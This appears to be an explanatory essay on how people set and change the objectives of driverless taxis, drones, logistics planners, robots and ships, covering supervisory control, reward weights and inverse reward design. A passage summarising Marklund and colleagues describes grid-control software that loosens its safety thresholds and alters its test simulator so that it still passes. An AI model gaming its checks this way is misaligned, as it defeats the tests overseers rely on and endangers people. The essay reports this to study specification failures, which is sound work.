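# Human control of objectives in automated driving, drones, logistics, robotic assembly and shipping

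## What is delegated to the machine and what people still decide

Automated cars, drones, delivery networks, assembly robots and ships now do much of the work that drivers, pilots, dispatchers, fitters and helmsmen once did. People still decide what goals the machine should pursue, what limits it must stay within, and when a plan no longer suits the situation. Engineers and psychologists were studying this division of labour long before the first driverless taxi, mostly in power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, and much of the vocabulary still comes from those settings.

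### One trip on Highway 101

In May 2026 Elliot Slade rode back to San Francisco in a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google. About five minutes into the drive along Highway 101, the taxi came to a construction zone, according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). It first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting at it to stop. The taxi then left the zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood.

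The *objective* of a trip like this is what people tell the system to achieve, including how much each goal counts against the others. Slade set part of it by naming a destination. Waymo's engineers had already set the rest by deciding how to weigh a quick arrival against a smooth ride and a wide margin around other cars. Passengers don't choose those weights. The *strategy* is the general way of reaching the objective, such as taking the freeway or waiting behind a blocked lane. *Execution* is the moment-to-moment steering, braking and accelerating that carries out the strategy. A *constraint* is a limit the system may not cross no matter what it would gain, such as a closed lane.

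Slade's taxi had a reasonable objective, but it seems to have treated closed road as open. Nothing in the news account points to clumsy steering. Waymo recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars over incidents of this kind, seven of which happened on Bay Area roads in a single day, and restricted its cars' access to freeways while it worked on improvements. People chose the freeway restriction as a constraint, and it took effect without anyone having to improve how the cars drive.

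Staff can also change a constraint in the middle of a ride. Business Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026) describes a taxi that halted with its passenger because the operations team had restricted an area after learning of a planned protest. Neuman's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reports that Waymo disabled a taxi and alerted police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from it. Disabling the taxi was an *override*, a human decision that replaces the system's own choice, and it also replaced the riders' choice.

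Riders have narrower powers. They can change the destination or add stops during the trip, as Waymo told Jalopnik in *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Waymo's *In-car features* also describes a "Pull over" button that riders can press to end the ride early, leaving the car to find a spot. Entering a new address changes the objective, but a car that takes another street to avoid a traffic jam is only *re-planning*, which means computing a new plan from new information while the objective and constraints stay the same.

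The Dutch psychologist John Michon divided human driving in a similar way in 1985. His *strategic* level covers whether, when and where to go and by which route. The *tactical* level covers manoeuvres in traffic, such as overtaking or choosing a speed, and the *operational* level covers the split-second corrections that keep a car in its lane. SAE International, an association of engineers, adopts his scheme in the most widely used vocabulary for driverless cars, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It groups the tactical and operational levels together as the "dynamic driving task", the part that a driving system can take over, and leaves the strategic level to the user.

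Michon's terms don't exactly match the ones above, because his strategic level includes both the destination, which is an objective, and the route, which is a strategy.

| Layer | On Slade's trip | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reach San Francisco, with the company's balance of speed, comfort and safety | Strategic |
| Strategy | Take Highway 101; merge, wait or leave the freeway | Strategic for the route, tactical for the manoeuvres |
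| Execution | Steer, brake, accelerate | Operational |

Whether a destination is an objective or a strategy also depends on whether one considers a single trip or a whole fleet. On a trip with a passenger, the destination is the objective. For a company that wants short waiting times across a city, sending an empty taxi to a particular corner is a strategy, and software can choose the corner. SAE International allows for this in ride-hailing and delivery fleets, where software may select timing, routes and even destinations, but in line with purposes that a human dispatcher or the dispatching company has defined.

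People can delegate fairly high-level decisions to a machine without giving up control of the objective, provided somebody chose to delegate them. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, that the person in charge of a walking robot doesn't decide where each foot lands, but has accepted that the machine will, as long as its steps don't conflict with a higher-level command. Greene also noted that someone who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee shouldn't break the law or spend all the company's money on it. People leave many such constraints unstated, and a machine with more freedom of action has more opportunities to violate one.

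### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, did much to establish *supervisory control* as the standard name for this arrangement. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, by Sheridan and Hennessy, defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes in systems that otherwise run automatically. The person who does this, the *operator*, supervises one or more machines and may change their objectives or strategy.

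Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* ("What is supervisory control?"), explains Sheridan's model, in which two computers sit between the operator and the physical process. The operator gives an instruction to the first computer, which interprets it and passes it to the second. The second computer sits close to the machinery and runs the feedback control, repeatedly measuring the state of the process and correcting it. The first computer receives signals about that state and turns them into something a person can read. The operator therefore mostly sees the process as the first computer presents it. If the display leaves out traffic cones, for example, a distant operator may have no other way of learning about them.

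People can supervise a machine closely or loosely. With what engineers call a human "in the loop", a person approves an action before the machine takes it. In an example from SAE, a car stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over, and a person elsewhere sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as a driver does with adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead. People can also set the objective and constraints beforehand and not watch individual actions. A driverless taxi mostly works this way on an ordinary stretch of road, though it may need a person's approval two streets later.

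The effect of a slow or absent person depends on how control is arranged. A machine that needs approval waits for an answer. A supervised machine carries on unless someone intervenes. If people only set the objective beforehand, a mistake in it can persist until someone notices the results.

The empty bag is a case of *remote assistance*, in which a person elsewhere sends advice or answers while the vehicle keeps control of its driving. In *remote driving*, the person controls the vehicle's movement directly. SAE International counts revising the vehicle's goals or tasks as remote assistance. It treats choosing the destination and departure time as dispatching, even when the same employee does both jobs.

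The split between human and machine looks different in each of the five sectors:

- A driverless car or truck steers, brakes and picks its route, while people set the destination and decide which roads and weather it may drive in.
- A drone keeps itself stable and follows a flight path, while people choose the delivery address or the structure to inspect and, in war, set what an armed drone may attack.
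- Logistics software assigns parcels to vehicles and puts the stops in order, while managers decide how much a late delivery matters compared with extra miles.
- An assembly robot picks up, aligns and joins parts, while engineers specify the product, the tolerances and how near a person may come.
- An automated ship holds its course and can manoeuvre around traffic, while people set the port, the arrival time and the safety margins, and a master remains responsible for the vessel.

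### What "autonomous" covers

According to Zilberstein's *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2015), a system usually counts as autonomous in artificial intelligence if it can make and carry out a plan for its assigned goals without human help, even when something unexpected happens. The goals still come from someone else. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because even the most advanced driving systems obey users' commands and so don't govern themselves, and because a car that depends on outside communication for important functions is better described as cooperative. When a company calls its vehicle autonomous, it usually means that the vehicle handles execution, and some of the strategy, under stated conditions.

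Those conditions, which the system is designed to work in, are called its *operational design domain*. They can include the type of road, the area, the weather, the time of day and the speed. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and on prescribed roads. A manufacturer may also set limits for business reasons, so they don't always show what the technology can do.

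Defining a driving system's domain is easier than keeping the car inside it. Rain may start, or dirt may cover the lane markings, and in SAE's scheme the driving system itself determines when such a change is serious enough to end normal operation. This looks to me like the weak point of relying on a domain, because the perception that guides the car must also detect when the car has gone beyond its limits. If the system gives no weight to a row of cones, for example, the cones won't cause it to stop.

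When a machine can't continue normally, it should enter a *fallback state*, such as stopping, landing or holding position. For cars, SAE calls this a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash. Waymo tells riders that its cars will pull over or, if that is safest, stop in the road. Stopping suits many other machines less well, because a drone that shuts off its motors falls and a ship without power drifts.

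Zilberstein judges a fallback state by whether a person can still rescue the task from it. When the Mars rover Curiosity detects certain irregularities, it enters a safe mode in which it keeps its battery charged, stays in contact with Earth and waits for engineers to make a new plan. If its battery ran flat with no way to recharge, the rover would be in what Zilberstein calls a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached even with human help. He proposes that planning software should put avoiding dead ends ahead of reaching the goal efficiently, and should allow for people who answer late or wrongly. In 2015 this was a research programme, and he acknowledged the lack of good models of how people respond.

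A person who steps in also needs *situational awareness*, which means knowing what is around the machine, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This takes time to build. Zilberstein cites driving research in which people who hadn't scanned across a curve about five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. A driver who takes control only two seconds before the curve doesn't know enough about the situation to steer well.

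### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of how automation affects operators, deals mainly with industrial plants. Designers there tended to regard the operator as unreliable and automated as much as they could. The operator was left with the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that included most of the hard ones.

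Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic process may handle it like a beginner, overcorrecting and making it swing around its target. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. Yet the operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator called in by an alarm has no time to do that. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

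Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when they fail. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, since operators can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

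When a computer is given a job because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, a person can't verify each decision as it happens. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task", and concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

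Bainbridge based this argument on earlier studies and industrial experience and ran no new experiment to test it. It has held up fairly well. A 2012 review, *The ironies of automation*, used case studies from three domains and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea to the usual remedies, including training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had noticed one such case, in which companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

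Driverless cars avoid part of this problem, because nobody has to regain rusty driving skills within seconds. At Level 4 of SAE's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, and its designers may prevent a passenger from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash. Unusual cases still go to a person, who has to understand a scene that the car couldn't handle. It is less clear whether that person's skills fade from lack of practice. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience, and someone who answers questions from a large fleet may see more odd situations in a week than a private driver sees in years. That advantage shrinks if the cars improve and the questions become rare.

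## Why an objective set in advance can stop fitting the situation

Some questions that machines send to people are about a missing fact, such as whether the object in the road is an empty bag. In other cases the machine's information is correct and it is following its instructions, but the situation has changed since people gave them. A little mathematics shows how this happens.

### What a planner computes

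Most planning software reduces an objective to a single number. For each possible plan it works out a cost for each thing people care about, such as travel time, fuel, discomfort or the risk of a crash. It multiplies each cost by a weight, adds up the results and looks for the plan with the lowest total:

> minimise w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ, subject to the constraints

The costs (C) depend on the plan and on current conditions. The weights (w) express how much each goal counts relative to the others. Only their ratios matter, since doubling every weight doesn't change which plan is best. Constraints rule out plans and are not part of the sum. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, usually reverse the sign and call the formula a *reward function*, which the software tries to maximise.

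In a fairly typical example from *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated car on a motorway plans its steering and acceleration for the next ten seconds. Three of the penalties in its objective concern the passenger: slow travel, abrupt acceleration and motion sickness. A fourth rises when the car is less than five seconds from a possible collision and carries half of the total weight. The constraints include a top speed of 25 metres per second and the edges of the road. The car carries out only the first quarter-second of its plan, then takes new measurements and plans the next ten seconds again.

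The car's plan can change four times a second while the weights and constraints stay the same. Re-planning more often lets the car respond faster to traffic, but it can't correct a weight that no longer suits the trip. Engineers typically tune the weights by experiment beforehand and leave them fixed once the vehicle is in use, according to *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026).

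Some controllers change their weights while the vehicle is driving. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes a type in which each weight is a function of a measured condition, such as speed or road curvature. The car can then put more weight on following its path closely when it enters a sharp bend. But the function comes from engineers or earlier training, so it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to measure.

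A machine can also adapt a great deal while its objective stays fixed. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) presents a robot that, after damage, relearns how its body responds. The robot can't observe its true reward once it is deployed, so the designers freeze the part of the software that predicts reward, which gives the robot a stable standard to relearn against.

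### Facts, permissions and priorities

Suppose a truck is carrying goods between two cities. Snow on the mountain road changes the facts, and so the costs in the formula. If the police close a bridge, that changes what is permitted, and so the constraints. If the customer phones to say that the load includes the only spare part that can restart a factory, that changes what matters most, and so the weights, even though the roads and the rules are the same.

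The truck can re-plan for the snow without human help, as long as its sensors or a weather service report it. Someone with the authority to close the bridge has to make that decision, but the closure can then reach the truck as an ordinary map update. The phone call is harder to handle automatically, because few companies have a data feed that captures what a customer has only just realised.

In *When does a human replan?*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2018) separate two of these cases in software for guiding a robot past enemy positions. The operator chooses a mixture of speed, stealth and efficiency, and the robot plans a path to match. In the first case, the enemy moves closer to the planned path, making it less stealthy than the operator wanted. The desired mixture is still the same, and the robot can propose, in less than two seconds, a new path that matches it. In the second, the operator decides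 halfway that speed now matters more than stealth, so even a path that matches the original mixture perfectly is wrong.

Shaikh and Goodrich's software prompts the operator at regular intervals, when the path drifts too far from the chosen mixture, and when a new path would pass an obstacle on the other side. The operator can also pause the robot at any time. The drift alarm compares the path with the recorded mixture, so it cannot detect a change in the operator's priorities. The regular prompts and the pause button give the operator a chance to report one. Shaikh and Goodrich had tested the triggers only in their own simulations and were still planning a user study, so it is unclear which ones users would find useful.

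Facts and priorities can be hard to separate, because a set of weights can contain a hidden assumption about the facts. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues used a language model to turn descriptions of a situation into weights for a simulated car joining a main road. One description was of a car that had safely joined the lane and faced no immediate risk of collision. When the car used the resulting weights from the start, before merging, it hit a vehicle that didn't give way. With cautious weights, it merged successfully but was then slow to pick up speed. Switching from the cautious weights to the faster ones after the merge solved both problems. The failure shows that weights that suit one moment can be dangerous a few seconds earlier, but not that the car needed a person, since a camera could probably detect when to switch.

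### A route that depends on the price of a loss

A company has a load to deliver, and its software finds two routes. Route A takes 10 hours, with a 2% chance of losing the load. Route B takes 14 hours, with a 0.2% chance. Each hour costs the company 1,000 euros. If L is the value that the company places on a loss, the expected costs in euros are:

> Route A: 10 × 1,000 + 0.02 × L
>
> Route B: 14 × 1,000 + 0.002 × L

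Route B takes extra time worth 4,000 euros but lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points. If L is the loss when the harm occurs, the two routes have the same expected cost when 0.018 × L = 4,000, which makes L about 222,000 euros.

| Value placed on a loss | Cost of Route A | Cost of Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100,000 | €12,000 | €14,200 | A |
| €222,222 | €14,444 | €14,444 | Equal |
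| €500,000 | €20,000 | €15,000 | B |

The software can keep most of this calculation up to date. If a storm raises the risk on Route A to 4%, the switching point falls to about 105,000 euros, and the planner can recompute that without human input. If the authorities close Route B, Route A is the better choice at any value of L, provided that making the trip is still acceptable. The figure of 1,000 euros an hour is also partly a human judgement, though wages and fuel bills determine much of it.

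No sensor measures L. An invoice may list the price of the goods, but that price is a poor guide to L when the load is a factory's only spare part or a medicine that a hospital is about to run out of. If a driver is on board, the most important thing at risk is the driver's life, which the invoice doesn't cover.

The person who supplies L only needs to judge whether it is above or below 222,000 euros, which should be easy for most loads. A wrong judgment costs little when L is close to that figure. For example, a dispatcher who guesses 200,000 euros when the true figure is 240,000 will choose the wrong route, at an average cost of 320 euros.

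The calculation also assumes that the company cares only about average costs. A small firm that would go bankrupt after one loss might reasonably take Route B at a much lower value of L. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) applies operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources, to autonomous systems. It argues that average performance is a weak guide when stakes are high, because rare events can account for most of the harm. The small firm could give L a higher value, or it could add a constraint that no route may carry more than a 1% risk of loss. Somebody has to decide whether the firm wants the constraint, which rules out Route A even for an urgent delivery, or a higher L, which still allows Route A if the delivery is urgent enough.

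### When the decision should go to a person

Software could choose the route alone if it had all the relevant information, if somebody entitled to set the weights had already done so, and if people had tested it in similar conditions. Even then, it would help if a bad choice could be put right afterwards. Reversing these conditions gives a test. Provided there is time for a person to act, the decision should go to a person when at least one of the following is true:

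- Relevant information lies outside the system's inputs.
- The interests of different parties conflict, and someone must have the authority to choose between them.
- The situation is unlike those in which people have tested the system.
- A mistake would cause irreversible harm.

Missing information is the easiest of these to fix. If dispatchers keep entering the value of a load by hand, the company can add a field for it to the order form so that they no longer have to. Better data reduce the need for a person but probably never eliminate it, because nobody can design a form that covers every kind of new information.

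Better data helps much less when interests conflict. A customer may want a delivery tonight while residents want no lorries after ten o'clock. Software can estimate how strongly each side feels, but someone still has to decide how much the residents' sleep counts against the customer's deadline, and answer for that choice. Dai and colleagues therefore make decision rights part of the design. Their framework specifies which commitments a system may make by itself and who may override it, and assigns a named owner to each kind of escalation.

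An untested situation is a problem even when everyone agrees on the goal. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward function was designed for clear weather and may not suit other conditions. The machine has to detect this change itself, just as it has to detect when it leaves its operational design domain. Dai and colleagues suggest monitoring indirect signs, such as near misses or a plan that repeatedly reaches its constraints. In their scheme, the system first restricts what it may do, then switches to a more conservative policy. If the risk remains high, it needs a person's authorisation to proceed.

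Taken literally, the condition about irreversible harm would cover nearly every car journey, since any crash can kill. It works better for separate, deliberate steps, such as firing a weapon or sending a ship into a storm. For the everyday risk of a crash, people have to decide beforehand, by setting the weights and constraints. Zilberstein proposes one way to do this, which is for planning software to put avoiding dead ends ahead of efficiency.

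The requirement that there be enough time excludes emergency braking and the constant corrections that keep a drone level. A person asked to approve an emergency stop would usually answer too late to prevent the crash. The time available also depends on the machine's fallback state, because a truck in a lay-by can wait for an answer much longer than a drone with a draining battery. Even when the machine can wait, the delay matters. In the route example, a four-hour wait would use up all the time that Route A could save.

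The test identifies decisions that software can't properly settle alone, but people may not settle them well either. Some of the evidence from logistics shows that human overrides can make results worse.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason to doubt that writing a better objective at the start can avoid this problem for very capable systems. They consider an agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and prove a lower bound on how much information about people's real preferences the objective must contain to be safe. The bound is the product of a quantity that reflects how much information it takes to pick out a safe outcome and 1/p, where p is the chance that the agent can bring about the most attainable outcome. When p is tiny, specifying one safe outcome is little use because the agent is unlikely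 to be able to bring it about, so the designer has to specify a huge number of alternatives.

In one illustration, software runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the software loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that it still passes the tests. People can correct each failure once they find it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

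The theorem rests on strong assumptions. In its basic version, an agent that knows one outcome is good learns nothing about any other, although a second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The theorem also concerns agents with an enormous range of actions, while a parcel router only chooses among roads. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an imperfect objective can be useful when the agent's capabilities are limited. The result has little bearing on delivery vans today, but it would matter more for a system that could rewrite its own safety checks.

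### Letting the machine work out the objective

A good argument for relying less on people is that their behaviour reveals a lot about their weights, even though most people can't state them as numbers. A dispatcher who regularly sends one type of cargo by Route B shows that losing it counts for more than about 222,000 euros. From enough such choices, software could estimate L for many kinds of load, apply it consistently, and update it faster than a busy office would.

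*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes car controllers that infer their weights from a person's driving, and others that adapt their constraints to how much risk someone will accept. In *Negotiating Control*, Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou (2024) propose refining a robot's rewards from the moments when its operator takes over. Their paper is a short proposal and includes no experiment.

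Language models can write the reward function. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave a model one instruction for a racing game: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The model wrote ten reward functions in each round, and the system trained a driver on each of the best five. A second model, which could process video, compared the drivers in pairs and chose a winner. One of the researchers then commented on the winner's driving, and the first model used the comments to write the next round.

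The method started from a single sentence. After four rounds, three of the ten runs had produced drivers that finished higher on average than GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing program, whose reward function experts had refined over a long period. The video model's judgments matched those of human judges 74% of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 79% of the time.

The final driver kept within limits on collisions and time off the track in all ten runs that included human comments, but in only three of ten when a language model wrote the comments instead. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now far behind the best models, so the gap may well be smaller today. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) introduces LEARN-Opt, a system that creates reward functions without being given a measure of success in advance.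 Somebody still has to choose the task, and in the racing experiment people also chose the limits that defined acceptable driving.

Another approach is to make the machine less sure of its objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that an engineer writes as evidence of what the engineer wants, not as a full definition of it. The engineer wrote it with certain training situations in mind, and might just as well have meant a different reward function that would have led to the same behaviour in those situations.

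The method needs a model of how engineers choose. If w* stands for the true weights and w̃ for the weights that the engineer writes down, it assumes:

> P(w̃ given w*) is proportional to exp(β × V)

V measures how well the training behaviour produced by w̃ scores under the true weights, and β represents how skilled the engineer is likely to be. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights. The robot samples plausible sets of weights and takes the path whose worst score across the sample is highest.

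Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its training map contained only dirt and grass, but 5% of the test map was lava, which the engineer had forgotten to mention. A robot that took its reward function literally would drive through the lava if that was the shortest way. With the inverse method, the robot went round, because a heavy penalty for lava would have made no difference in training and so couldn't be ruled out. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, but it did worse when software had already sorted the terrain into the familiar types.

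The same reasoning applies to the delivery routes. Suppose an engineer enters 50,000 euros for L, tests the planner on Routes A and B, and is satisfied when it picks A. Any value below about 222,000 euros would have given the same result. Later the planner has to choose between two new routes, one taking 10 hours with a 5% risk and the other 14 hours with a 1% risk. It will pick the safer route only if L is above 100,000 euros, so with L set to 50,000 it picks the riskier one. A planner using inverse reward design would treat values up to roughly 222,000 euros as plausible, and if it planned for the worst case, it would choose the safer route.

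This caution makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things its owner would like. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving the problem. The method also depends on people to write the first objective and to supply a range of alternatives that includes one close to the true objective. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method assumes the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. If the engineer's objective was wrong even there, the method starts from bad evidence.

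The motorway controller that Mo and colleagues published in October 2026 learns from the passenger instead. It uses a score for the passenger's emotions during each trip, which a monitoring system in the car might provide. After every eight trips, it compares pairs of trips, treats the one with the higher average score as the one the passenger preferred, and updates its weights for speed, smoothness and motion sickness. It does not change the weight on collision risk, which people set.

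All the passengers were simulated. They combined three personalities with low, medium or high susceptibility to motion sickness, and the car made 256 practice trips for each of the nine combinations. The average emotion score rose in seven of the nine. The car had no collisions, although a separate safety check had to intervene on 1.6% of the control steps during practice.

The failures show more clearly what people still need to do. "Zoey" likes speed but is miserable once her motion sickness passes a threshold. When she was highly susceptible, her sickness was above that threshold for almost eight seconds on one of four test trips, and her average score fell from 0.7 to −33. A weighted sum lets the car trade a little more sickness for a little more speed, but Zoey needed a constraint on sickness, which a person would have to add because the method can't. For "Alice", the problem was the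 signal people had chosen. Her emotion score depended only on speed, so the car learned to drive faster and roughly doubled her motion sickness when she was highly susceptible. The learning worked as designed, but the score left out sickness, which a real passenger would care about.

Mo and colleagues also assume that a passenger's preferences stay the same throughout the learning. This is reasonable for someone's general taste in driving, but it excludes a passenger whose priorities change during the trip, for example after a call from the hospital. Irreversible harms raise a related difficulty, because a system that learns from experience needs examples, and it would be unacceptable to let many fatal crashes happen to provide them.

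Learning also leaves open whose preferences should count. The simulated car learns from one passenger. Its collision weight and safety check help it avoid hitting other road users, but no term in its objective covers their comfort or fear. A real passenger might enjoy a faster ride that frightens the cyclist in the next lane. More data about the passenger wouldn't help. Even if the car also had the cyclist's emotion score, someone would have to decide how to weigh it against the passenger's.

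## How a person changes the objective while the machine is working

Once someone has decided that the cyclist's comfort should count for more, a person still has to instruct the car. Instructions to a working machine range from a new goal for a whole fleet to a turn of a steering wheel. The table lists them from broadest to narrowest, using the example of one operator supervising five drones that are searching for a missing walker.

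| Instruction | Example | What the machine does | What the operator must know | How a mistake spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | Stop searching and guide the rescue team | Makes a new plan for every drone | Why the old goal no longer fits | All five drones work efficiently towards the wrong thing |
| New constraint | Stay out of the north-west valley | Discards every plan that enters the valley | Where the danger is and when it will end | Nobody searches the valley until someone lifts the limit |
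| Changed weight | Count battery life for more | Scores the possible plans again | How far the weight can move before the plan changes | Many later choices shift slightly, or one plan flips suddenly |
| Choice of plan | Take the second of three routes | Carries out that route | How the routes differ and what the list leaves out | The harm mostly stays within that route |
| Answer to a question | "That shape is a rock" | Treats the answer as a fact and continues | What the shape really is | One drone flies on and leaves the walker behind |
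| Direct control | Steer one drone by hand | Follows each movement of the stick | Position, speed, obstacles and delay | The error reaches the motors at once |

A mistake in a broad instruction affects more machines, but the operator often has some time to notice it. A mistake in a narrow instruction usually affects one machine and can cause damage within seconds.

### Delegation by prepared plans

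*Delegation Architectures* (Miller, 2005) models the control of uncrewed military vehicles on how a manager delegates work to a subordinate. It lists five ways to delegate. The operator can give the machine a goal, which it may use any means to reach, or a plan, which it must follow regardless of the outcome. The operator can also list things to avoid, or things that any plan must include. In all four cases, the machine must report when it can't comply. The fifth way is a policy, which states how valuable different outcomes are and leaves the machine to get as much value as it can.

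If the situation changes and a drone's route stops working, a drone with a goal should look for another way to reach it. A drone with a plan is only required to fly the route, so its operator has to notice that the route no longer serves its purpose.

Miller's Playbook software works like a sports team's book of rehearsed moves. The operator picks a "play", such as denying the enemy the use of an airfield. The software has a model of the stages involved: flying in, attacking, flying out and perhaps suppressing air defences. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then leave the software to complete the plan. Five selections can be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator who has more time, or trusts the software less, can specify each stage in detail.

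These shortcuts depend on a play having the same meaning for the operator and the software. For example, a standard play begins with take-off, which makes no sense for a drone that is already in the air. Miller built this prototype for planning before a flight and was still adapting the idea to changes made in flight. He had not yet rigorously tested whether it improved people's performance, and he acknowledged that delegating to a poorly matched subordinate can create more work than it saves.

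He also built a policy system for sharing out scarce radio capacity on a battlefield. A commander might value requests for weather information at 0.2 in general, but at 0.8 when they come from a reconnaissance task. The software tries the most specific rule first. When several commanders have an interest in a request, it combines their values up the chain of command. In one example, a unit's commander values a request at 0.9, the next commander's 0.5 replaces that figure, and the system averages the 0.5 with the top commander's 0.7 to get 0.6. Someone had to decide beforehand whether each commander's value would replace a subordinate's or be averaged with it.

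### Showing what a weight does

Few people can say offhand whether privacy should have a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Wohlrab (2024), in *Software-Enabled Solutions for Human-on-the-Loop Autonomous Systems*, describes a method in which people compare goals in pairs instead. Someone might answer that travel time matters nine times as much as safety and seven times as much as privacy, and that safety and privacy matter equally. These answers are slightly inconsistent, but a standard calculation turns them into weights of about 0.8 for travel time and 0.1 for each of the others.

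The operator also needs to see how the weights affect the plan. In one of Wohlrab's examples, lowering the priority of privacy from 1 to 0.8 has no effect on a robot's route, but at 0.7 the robot switches to a faster route that intrudes more on people's privacy. An operator who sees no response to a small change might keep adjusting the weight until the plan changes suddenly. When Wohlrab's team asked participants which explanations helped, all of them chose a picture of the best route and a comparison between routes, while 57% chose a written explanation of why one route beat another. Judging from the percentages, it seems that only seven people took part.

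The robot-path display by Shaikh and Goodrich uses colour to show the trade-off between speed (red), stealth (green) and fuel efficiency (blue). The operator can mix the colours, and each path on the map is coloured according to its balance of the three. A green path may turn red when an enemy approaches it.

To decide when a path has drifted too far, the software scales each cost to between 0 and 1 and treats the costs as a list of numbers, a. It compares them with the list b that the operator's chosen colour implies:

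> similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 when the costs are in the same proportions. When it falls below a threshold, the display shows the old path as a dashed line and a new one as a solid line, and the operator chooses between them. For example, a mostly stealthy path might have scaled costs of 0.4 for time and 0.1 for exposure to the enemy, in line with the chosen colour. If exposure rises to 0.4, the similarity drops to 0.86. But if both original costs double, it stays at 1, because the formula compares only proportions. The regular prompts are therefore still worth keeping, since the drift alarm can miss a path that has become worse in every respect.

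A person can also correct the machine's behaviour with a nudge and let it infer the new weights. This is difficult because one nudge changes several things at once, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from an obstacle. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines the nudge with a spoken reason, which helps the software work out which change the person cared about.

### An experiment with adjustable objectives

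*Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) is the most detailed test of operators changing weights during a mission. This MIT study had 30 participants, all students or researchers aged 18 to 38, and only one had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles: two search aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. They had to find ten hidden, moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones when the rules allowed it.

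The vehicles divided the work by bidding. Each vehicle bid on the tasks that would most improve the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. Operators identified targets, requested searches of particular areas, approved every weapon launch, and accepted, changed or rejected the planner's proposed schedules, but they couldn't give orders to individual vehicles. A display showed the current and proposed schedules side by side, along with a working copy. The operator could drag a task that had been left out into the working copy to see what the vehicles would have to give up to do it.

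Ten people used a planner with a fixed objective. The other twenty could change the objective by choosing among five goals: covering ground, searching areas they had picked, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten of these twenty could select only one goal at a time, and the other ten could select any combination. Each selected goal received a weight of 1 and each unselected goal received 0.05, except destroying targets, which received 0 when unselected.

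Each operator completed two 20-minute missions, one with fixed instructions and one with instructions that changed every five minutes. In the latter, operators first had to cover as much ground as possible, then search two southern areas, then track every target closely, and finally destroy all the hostile ones. The rules forbade them to destroy anything for the first ten minutes.

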